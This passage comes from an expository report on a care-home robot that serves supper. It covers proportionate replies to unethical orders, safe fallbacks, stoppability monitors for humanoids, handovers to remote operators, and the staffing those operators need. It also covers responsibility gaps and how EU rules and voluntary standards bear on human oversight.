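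The robot's wording should also fit the offence. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos in which somebody asks a robot for a hint in a board game or asks it to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot either replied mildly, "Are you sure that you should be asking me", or said that the request was wrong. People found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less for it. They found the mild reply slightly too soft for the wallet, but it did not make looking in the wallet seem more acceptable. This suggests that the danger in the earlier experiments came from the robot's apparent willingness to obey, and that a question expressing doubt about the order is safe. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested proportionate replies to unethical orders on 200 people. Their results also support matching the reply to the offence, but only with some of the strategies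 that people use on one another. Participants found indirect hints from a robot irritating or uncanny, so the robot should say what it objects to.

The robot will sometimes refuse a proper order because its model is missing something. The care worker can usually do the job herself, so a mistaken refusal often delays her by only a few minutes. It is worse if she needs the robot urgently, for example to fetch a resident's inhaler from somebody else's drawer. The robot should therefore accept a plausible reason, record it, and leave a manager to check later whether it was true. A dishonest employee could exploit this, so a plausible reason shouldn't be enough for a few orders, such as taking money.

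An order to stop is an exception to all of this. The supper robot should obey it from anyone, including a confused resident or a visiting child whose other orders it would ignore. Stopping without good reason might let the supper get cold, but that is less serious than the injury the robot could cause by arguing.

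## Waiting safely and handing over to a person

A robot on wheels can usually stop as soon as it is told to, but a two-legged one may fall over if it stops at the wrong moment. A robot that asks for help has a similar problem, because it needs something safe to do until the answer comes. It may have to keep doing this for several minutes if everyone who could help is busy.

### Choosing a fallback

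The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing when it asks. For the supper robot, the home could plan these:

| Why the robot is waiting | Risky fallback | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know which bowl to heat | Heating the likelier one | Leaving both on the counter |
| A wet plate is slipping | Freezing with the plate in the air | Lowering the plate to the counter |
| A trolley blocks the corridor | Standing in front of the fire door | Backing into a wider part of the corridor with the tray level |
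| A resident has refused supper | Holding the tray in front of him | Putting the tray down and moving away |

A fallback also needs a time limit. Soup goes cold, so the robot could call a second helper after three minutes and take the tray back to the kitchen after ten. An emergency button that cuts power to the wheels keeps the robot in place, but if it also cuts power to the gripper, the robot may drop a hot bowl.

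Driverless vehicles show why standing still isn't always safe. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that a lorry whose request for help goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A car that stops in the road protects its passengers but can block everyone else. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is bringing in licensing and emergency response plans after driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. A supper robot that stops across a bedroom door could block a nurse, so staff need a way to release its brakes and push it aside.

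### When a humanoid can stop safely

A factory arm bolted to the floor stops moving when somebody cuts its power. A humanoid needs power to balance, so it would collapse if its power were cut, possibly onto somebody, as the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains. Engineers therefore give it a fallback movement that ends in a stable standing position. Even this can be unsafe if the robot is holding something or people are close to it.

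PRISM, which Carnegie Mellon and Siemens publicised in September 2026, estimates whether the fallback would work at a given moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the stoppability of a state x, meaning the robot's position and movement at one moment, as

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the standing position in time without falling or hitting anything, if the fallback starts in x)

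A state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is at least α, the probability of success that the engineers require. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a humanoid with 29 joints, so they train a neural network to estimate it:

1. They record the robot doing its normal job.
2. They load moments from the recording into a simulator, start the fallback from each one, and label the moment safe or unsafe according to the result.
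3. They train the network to predict the labels.
4. They record more runs, take extra samples from the parts where the network tends to be wrong, and train it again.

The fourth step saves effort because most moments are plainly safe and the network learns little from them. In simulation, with 7,339 labelled moments from 54 runs, PRISM recognised 88 per cent of unsafe moments and 94 per cent of safe ones. Evenly spaced sampling needed 12,564 moments from 54 runs to do about as well. With 7,212 evenly spaced moments from 30 runs, the network recognised only 78 per cent of unsafe moments, though some of that gap probably comes from the smaller number of runs.

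The robot had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it across the room and put it down. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, typically because its upper body hit something during the fallback movement. A humanoid with its hands in a dishwasher would have the same problem.

Engineers can make the monitor more cautious, but it then raises more false alarms. These are results from simulation:

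| Setting | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% |

On five new runs with a real humanoid, the monitor recognised 94 per cent of the moments when stopping was unsafe and 70 per cent of those when it was safe. It would therefore give a false warning at the other 30 per cent of safe moments.

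Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99 per cent meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade for safety equipment. This seems premature. The monitor's 99.4 per cent detection rate comes from simulation, and in another simulated test, where the floor had more grip than usual, it missed a quarter of unsafe moments. A safety grade also has to cover the sensors, the computer and the fallback.

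For now, PRISM warns a human operator. It could eventually start the fallback itself, before the robot reaches a position where stopping would fail. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a last resort. The robot tries to stop only if two separate estimates both indicate that it can, and otherwise damps its joints and falls. Falling this way may protect the robot, but it could still injure a frail resident standing next to it. Standards for humanoids are at an early stage, and IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, treats stability as one of three main themes for future standards. Until those standards exist, a care home has a good reason to prefer wheeled robots.

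### A handover, step by step

Most driverless-vehicle companies avoid handing over control by having the vehicle ask a remote operator for information or approval while it keeps driving itself. When an operator does take control, for example to steer the supper robot's arm round a jammed cupboard door, the handover has five steps.

1. **Warning.** The robot should call while it can still keep things safe. The cars of Motional, another company that wrote to Markey, usually stop or slow right down before asking.
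2. **Information.** The operator needs to know what the robot was trying to do, what it has already tried and what it will do if nobody answers. Motional's letter describes a car that sends a proposed plan along with its request, so the operator can approve the plan or suggest another.
3. **Time to take over.** The robot keeps to its fallback while the operator looks at the scene and decides what to do.
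4. **Confirmation.** The operator accepts control, the robot confirms it, and a light on the robot tells people nearby that somebody is steering. Tesla lets its remote staff steer a car only as a last resort. They have to start from a standstill, and the system first checks the connection and the state of the car.
5. **Return of control.** The operator tells the robot what has changed, and the robot looks at the scene again before it moves. ThriftyDAgger's stricter test for giving control back to the robot would be useful here.

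The third step can take much longer than a designer expects. In a driving simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017, 26 people needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver leaves the slower half too little time.

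A plate that slips from a metre up hits the floor in less than half a second, so no person can take over in time. The robot needs to respond automatically to anything that fast, and people should deal with what comes afterwards. The same applies to cars. Waymo, the largest driverless-taxi company in the United States, wrote to Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff do not help its cars avoid collisions in real time.

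The connection adds further delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds for the companies that provided figures. It criticises Waymo for using operators in the Philippines, where the delay is 250 milliseconds instead of 150. Although an extra tenth of a second matters a great deal for steering, it matters very little to an operator who takes several seconds to read and answer a question.

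A wrong answer is a more serious problem. All the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The case shows a limit of this safeguard. A vehicle can reject a route that would hit something it can see, but if it asks for help because it doesn't understand the scene, it may not be able to tell that the answer is wrong. This is another reason for the supper robot to ask only the nurse about medicine or allergies.

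### The ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation can increase the problems it was supposed to remove. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, summarise three ironies:

- The more advanced the automatic system, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes.
- A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves her the tasks that he couldn't work out how to automate, often without adequate support.
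- An employer installs the machine because it does the job better or more cheaply than the operator, then asks her to check that it is doing the job properly.

A remote operator for the supper robot would face all three. The robot would deliver 29 suppers without her, and she would step in only for the thirtieth, with a jammed door and an upset resident, which she would see through a camera. If she had never served supper in that home, she might not notice that anything else was wrong.

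People are also poor at watching for rare events. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Constant watching is therefore a weak safeguard, and it gets weaker as the robot improves and failures become rarer. A robot that calls when it needs help avoids this problem for the failures it detects, but somebody else still has to notice the rest.

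Care workers' skills can also fade when they rarely have to help the robot. Suppose the robot needs help with 3 per cent of 30 suppers an evening, and six care workers share the calls equally. Each of them then handles a problem about once a week. If a better robot needs help with 0.3 per cent, each handles one about every two months, and the remaining problems are probably harder.

Recent evidence from medicine suggests that this loss can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for finding growths in the bowel. In examinations without the aid, experienced doctors found growths that can turn cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction, but in only 22.4 per cent in the few months afterwards. This is a large drop, though differences in patients or workload could explain some of it, because the study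 compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use the aid at random.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, care workers are unlikely to forget how to carry a tray, but they are more likely to lose the habit of noticing who has left his food or working out why the robot has stopped.

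The home could keep people in practice in several ways:

- Staff could serve supper without the robot one evening a week. This costs time, but it also prepares them for a breakdown and gives them a regular look at every resident.
- They could practise on past failures. May Mobility, another company in Markey's inquiry, turns requests that its staff handled badly into simulations for training.
- The robot could sometimes ask a care worker for her opinion before showing its own, so that she has to diagnose the problem herself. It should do this rarely, because each exercise is also an interruption.
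- Remote operators could spend some shifts in the homes they serve.

Practice doesn't help much if people lack basic information about the machine. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about software that could push the nose of the plane down. The software contributed to two fatal crashes. Staff should therefore learn what an update has changed before they have to take over from the robot.

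### Remote operators in 2026

Woowa Brothers, which owns the South Korean delivery service Baemin, runs more than 20 delivery robots in a district of Seoul. According to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. The company credits a switch from having operators watch every robot continuously to giving them a specific task when a robot needs help. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

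The 99.2 per cent in the headline is a share of distance, not of journeys. If a person steered a robot for 20 metres of every 2.5-kilometre trip, the robot would need help on every trip but still cover 99.2 per cent of the distance alone. Waiting ten minutes at a kerb for an answer would not add to the assisted distance either. Woowa Brothers says how far interventions per delivery have fallen but not how many remain, which a buyer would need to know to plan staffing. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that the American operator Serve Robotics says new software has cut supervisor interventions by a third, but without the original number this is of little use for planning either.

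Driverless-taxi companies are just as reluctant to publish this rate. All seven that Markey asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does say that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides a week. This is about 43 cars per staff member, though some cars will have been parked or charging.

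These figures also put a limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. If they were busy every minute, the average ride would get

11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes

of their time. The true figure must be lower, since they spend some time waiting for requests. So Waymo's cars clearly do most of their own driving, but the calculation can't show whether they ask for help once in ten rides or several times in each. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before a person answers. It could publish both the number of requests and the number of answers the cars used, which would settle the matter.

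Working conditions vary a lot, judging by the companies' letters to Markey:

| Company | Working time | Breaks | Can remote staff steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour shifts, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | No |
| May Mobility | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch | No |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch | Yes, at up to 10 miles an hour |

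May Mobility's frequent breaks look sensible given Mackworth's results. A 12-hour night shift is harder to defend, even with Aurora's policy of letting tired staff take time off. The number of requests also matters, because someone who answers a question every two minutes tires for different reasons than someone who waits all night for one.

Robots in private homes can need far more human time than Waymo's cars. When one of 1X's experts guides NEO through a half-hour chore, the expert is busy for the full half hour, so one person could guide at most two such chores an hour. Such a service can't approach Waymo's number of machines per person until the robot does most chores by itself and asks only short questions.

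### How many robots one person can help

The number of robots per operator matters less to a resident than how long the robot waits. A simple queue model can estimate this. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that the operator answers them in order, and that most answers are short but a few are long. If λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the operator could answer in an hour of constant work, the average wait before she starts helping is

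λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ)) hours

Suppose each robot asks once an hour and help takes two minutes on average, so μ is 30. With 20 robots, the wait is 20 ÷ (30 × 10) = 1/15 of an hour, or four minutes. With 25 robots, it is 25 ÷ (30 × 5) = 1/6 of an hour, or ten minutes.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 1% |
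| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 36% |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes | 67% |

With 30 robots, the queue would keep growing. Paying for an operator who is idle for a third of her shift keeps the wait short. If two operators share 50 robots instead of each looking after their own 25, the average wait also falls from ten minutes to about four and a half.

The model is too pessimistic in assuming that requests keep coming at the same rate however many robots are stuck. If a waiting robot can't make another request, and each robot asks for help once per hour of normal running, the average wait is about two and a half minutes with 20 robots and just over four minutes with 25.

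It is too optimistic if a few problems take very long to solve. For any pattern of help times, the average wait is

λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × E[S]))

where S is the time that one request takes, E means the average, and λ is now the number of requests per minute. Suppose 95 per cent of requests take one minute and 5 per cent take 21 minutes. The average is still two minutes, but with 20 robots the wait rises from 4 minutes to 11.5, because everyone else has to wait behind the long cases. The operator should therefore pass these to somebody else. Waymo has a separate team of senior staff for collisions and other complicated events.

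Requests for help also tend to arrive together. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's driverless taxis have malfunctioned during power cuts and got caught in traffic jams on 4 July. After a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights in the city, Waymo said that a surge of requests from its cars had created a backlog and added to the congestion. An operator who can easily handle the average load may be overwhelmed just when the robots most need help.

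Care homes have a surge like this every evening, because they all serve supper at about the same time. If 20 homes share one operator and each robot asks for help three times within the same hour, she gets 60 requests and can answer only 30. Three operators sharing the work would cut the average wait to just under a minute, but the firm would have to find them other work for the rest of the day. Before the second manager relies on a remote operator instead of a care worker, the contract should guarantee a maximum wait at six in the evening, because a whole-day average would hide the evening delays.

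## Assigning responsibility and following written rules

A guaranteed maximum wait gives the home grounds for complaint if the remote operator answers late, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if a resident comes to harm in the meantime. The robot can't be responsible, since it has no money to pay damages and nobody would gain anything by punishing it, so the difficulty is deciding which people are. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) also treats the subject as one of human responsibility.

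### Three accidents at supper

Suppose the care home has three accidents in one winter.

In November, the robot mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, heats it without asking and starts a small fire. The maker is responsible if it calibrated the robot badly. The home is responsible if it bought enamelled metal bowls after the calibration and told nobody, or if the manager set the penalty for asking so high that the robot hardly ever asked. The care worker is not responsible, because she never got the chance to decide.

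In December, the robot asks an agency worker whether a resident with a nut allergy can have the soup. She says yes, and the resident has an allergic reaction. If she had the allergy list in her pocket and didn't look, she deserves some of the blame. If it was her first shift and she had never seen the list, far more of the blame belongs to the manager, who had allowed the robot to ask anyone on duty medical questions.

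A resident who has just had his insulin refuses supper. The robot calls the nurse, but she is helping someone who has fallen and can't answer for twenty minutes. By then his blood sugar is dangerously low. The robot called the right person, and she was right to stay with the person who had fallen. Responsibility lies with whoever decided that one nurse was enough for the evening and whoever gave the robot nobody else to call.

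Compensation is separate from blame. New EU rules on defective products apply to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured resident has to show that the robot was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. That could help after the November fire, but not in January, when the robot worked as intended.

### Responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. We normally blame people only for things they could have foreseen and influenced. The maker of an ordinary microwave can foresee how it will behave, but a robot that keeps learning after it is sold may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either its maker or its owner.

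Suppose the November fire happened because the robot had retrained on the staff's answers all autumn and stopped asking about bowls, since the answer had always been "the plastic one". Everybody involved could have predicted that a learning robot would sometimes learn the wrong thing, and they could have stopped it from changing its own rules about what goes in a microwave. They are responsible for taking that risk, even though nobody foresaw this particular fire. If they had taken every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame, as is true of some accidents without robots.

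Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that "responsibility" covers several different things, each of which can go missing. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list the four gaps they distinguish:

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody was careless, but the microwave caught fire |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain what happened to the people affected | The manager can't tell a resident's daughter why the robot didn't ask |
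| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | The inspector who approved the robot doesn't know what it has learned since |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and who can do it | The maker and the manager each assume that the other checks new bowls |

The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to close, because the home only has to assign a named person to each check. Good records can close the two accountability gaps. Neither measure will identify a culprit when nobody is to blame, and a home that looks for one anyway will probably blame somebody junior.

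In 2018, Sven Nyholm replied to the worry about responsibility gaps. He thinks the worry comes from picturing the robot as acting alone, when it usually works in partnership with people who set its goals, supervise it and can stop it. These people are in charge, so they are responsible for what the robot does under their direction. The supper robot carries trays because the manager put it on the round, and she can take it off.

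I find no gap in that argument for a robot with one boss, but the supper robot has several.

The robot's maker rewrites its software overnight, the manager chooses its route and settings, and the care worker tells it which bowl to heat. Nyholm's reply shows that somebody is responsible, but not how to divide the responsibility. A sensible rule is to divide it according to what each of them could know and change.

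### Control that means something

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions in 2018 for "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

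Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot. A robot that reliably puts the tray down when a resident says no meets the tracking condition on that point, even with no one watching. A person can also press a button and still lack control. Suppose the second manager's remote operator has five seconds to approve a plan from a picture of two bowls, and nobody has told her that one is enamelled metal. Her name will be in the log next to the decision, but she didn't understand enough to meet the tracing condition.

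The account doesn't specify how much a person has to understand, and no one fully understands a large vision-language model. In a care home, it should be enough for the person to know which mistakes the robot tends to make, what it will do if she says nothing, and how to stop it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the firm behind it.

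In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about drivers' inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but people are so bad at watching for rare events that Uber should have expected a safety driver to stop looking.

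Requests for help can create the same problem. If a robot asks "Is this bowl safe to heat?" forty times an evening, a busy care worker will say yes every time, and after a fire her approval will be in the log. The maker has then shifted the blame to her just by having the robot ask. Before blaming a helper, the home should check whether she had the necessary information, enough time, the authority to say no, and a workable alternative if she refused.

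### Two codes for people who build and use robots

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had to avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order. Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, objected in 2009 that these laws make the robot responsible for safety, although legally it is only a product. They proposed three replacements, which come to this:

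1. People may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can transfer control smoothly to others and keeps to the other two laws.

The second law would allow the supper robot to politely refer a visitor's order to the nurse. The third law requires designers to work out in advance when control should be transferred, and to whom. Sometimes the machine should keep control, as when an aircraft's software blocks a pilot's command because there is no time to discuss it. Murphy and Woods also want robots to carry recorders like those in aircraft.

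They don't accept unpredictability as an excuse. A designer may not be able to foresee a particular disturbance, but some disturbance is almost certain, so the robot has to be ready for one. The disturbance in the January case, a busy nurse, was especially easy to predict.

The overriding principle of Riek and Howard's *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014) is respect for people, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. Among other things, the code calls for predictable behaviour, indicators that show what the robot is doing, an obvious way to switch it off, and decisions that investigators can reconstruct for a court. On handovers, Riek and Howard recommend planned practice so that operators keep their skills, and they leave open whether a robot should always hand over when a situation calls for moral judgment.

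The code requires a kill switch only "to the greatest extent consistent with reasonable design objectives", and the same qualification applies to status indicators, privacy and informed consent. A maker could argue that almost any omission served a reasonable design objective. The principle about reconstructing decisions has no such exception, which makes it the most useful one after an accident. Neither code contains a principle about people who lose their jobs to a robot.

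### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a robot to ask for help. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), most of it applies from 20 January 2027, and machines that reach the market before then must meet a 2006 directive instead.

Where relevant, a machine that moves around by itself must have a link that alerts a remote supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate without this link. This duty to raise the alarm is narrower than a duty to ask, so a robot that doesn't know which pudding a resident wants may guess.

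Through this link, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to safety. An operator who steers the robot from a distance needs a proper remote control, and the robot must stop by itself if she loses control or the signal fails.

Several other requirements bear on requests for help:

- Where relevant, the robot must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.
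- Designers should avoid work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring, and work at a pace set by the machine.
- The information a robot gives must not overload the operator.
- An object that the robot is holding must not fall, so an emergency stop that drops a hot bowl would be a design fault.
- The robot must not change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.

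A maintenance clause also requires makers to limit the need for operators to intervene. That is sensible for clearing jams, but it would be a poor reason to make a robot ask fewer questions about allergies.

The regulation requires machines to log interventions and versions of their safety software for five years. Robots that learn must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. These logs exist only so that makers can prove compliance when a national authority asks. The regulation doesn't give the home or an injured resident the right to see them, so the home should get access written into its contract.

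### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. This oversight is meant to address risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping and accuracy among those requirements.

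All of this gives people the power to step in, but it doesn't require the system to ask for their help. A robot that never asked for help could still comply, as long as someone could notice its mistakes and stop it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If enforced, the duty to give overseers authority and support would be a good defence against moral crumple zones.

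However, these articles will mostly not apply directly to robots. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and most of the act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that this change is meant to spare makers from complying with two overlapping sets of rules. The regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

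The European Commission must now add requirements equivalent to those in the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must include human oversight and record keeping, but not Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers about high-risk systems before using them at work. Unless the Commission does more than it has to, a care worker will have no right under the AI Act to be told about a high-risk robot before it arrives, although she would have that right for high-risk software that ranks job applicants.

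However, the act also counts AI as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. A robot that learns which staff are most helpful and sends its requests to them arguably does this. If so, Article 26 would apply to that function from December 2027, and the manager would have to tell staff about it.

Older employment law gives workers more protection than any of the new rules. Since 1989, an EU directive has required employers to consult workers about how new technology will affect their safety and health. Other directives require consultation before large-scale redundancies. None of these directives prevents an employer from replacing one care worker with a robot.

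### Voluntary standards

ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, is more relevant to the supper robot than ISO 10218, the best-known robot safety standard. ISO 10218 is for industrial robots, and the scope of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and machines that lift people. A salesperson who cites ISO 10218 in a care home is therefore citing a standard that doesn't cover the robot.

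In factories, the 2025 edition is an improvement. It incorporates the safety requirements for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate document, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector that staff can lock in each position, so that a robot can't switch to automatic while somebody is guiding it by hand. Other standards deal with ethics more broadly:

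| Standard | Human control | Warnings and explanations | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Lockable choice of operating mode | Information for installers and users | Documents for each stage from design to disposal |
| BS 8611 (Britain, 2016) | People, not robots, are responsible | Guidance on avoiding deception and misplaced trust | An assessment of ethical risks |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | Designers consult the people affected | Open communication about ethical choices | A register of the values at stake |
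| IEEE 7001 (2021) | – | Levels of transparency, including answers to "why did you do that?" | Recordings for accident investigators |

Of the four, only BS 8611 lists loss of employment as a hazard. It recommends that designers assess the hazard and suggests ways to reduce it, but the standard is voluntary guidance. IEEE 7001 lets a builder choose how transparent a robot should be, and a buyer should ask which level the builder chose for each group of people. None of the four requires a robot to ask for help when it is unsure.

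### Records an assessor should demand

Because the rules leave so much open, an assessor, such as a care inspector or the home's insurer, has to rely mostly on the contract and the home's own records. The assessor should ask for five things.

1. **Test results.** These should cover every trial, including failures, with the date, the conditions and the software version. After the November fire, the assessor would first check whether anyone had tested the version that was running that evening, with the bowls that were in the cupboard.

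2. **Chosen costs and limits.** The home should record the penalty for each kind of mistake, the price of an interruption, the maximum acceptable risk of injury, and who approved each figure. The assessor can then check that the robot follows them. With the costs in Pathak and Krishna's example, it should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 59 per cent. If the log shows it going ahead at 45 per cent, either the software is faulty or somebody has changed the settings.

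3. **Requests and answers.** Each entry needs the time, the question, what the robot showed the helper, whom it asked, the answer, and what it did while it waited. The log must also cover decisions that the robot made without asking, along with its confidence in each. Otherwise there would be no record of the decision that caused the November fire. Allergies and refused meals are medical information, so the assessor should see names only when investigating a particular accident.

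4. **Staffing.** The rota should show who was on duty, what else they had to do, and which questions they had the training and authority to answer. Suppose the robot made 60 requests in January and eight waited more than five minutes, seven of them on evenings with a single nurse. The log alone might make her look slow. With the rota beside it, the assessor can see that the home needed a second nurse or a different person for the robot to call.

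5. **Consultation with workers.** The home should record what it told staff before the robot arrived, what they objected to and what it changed as a result. It should also record any agreement about hours, retraining and the use of their answers to train the robot. The assessor should then talk to a few of the staff without the manager in the room, including somebody from an agency and, if possible, the porter who used to carry the trays.
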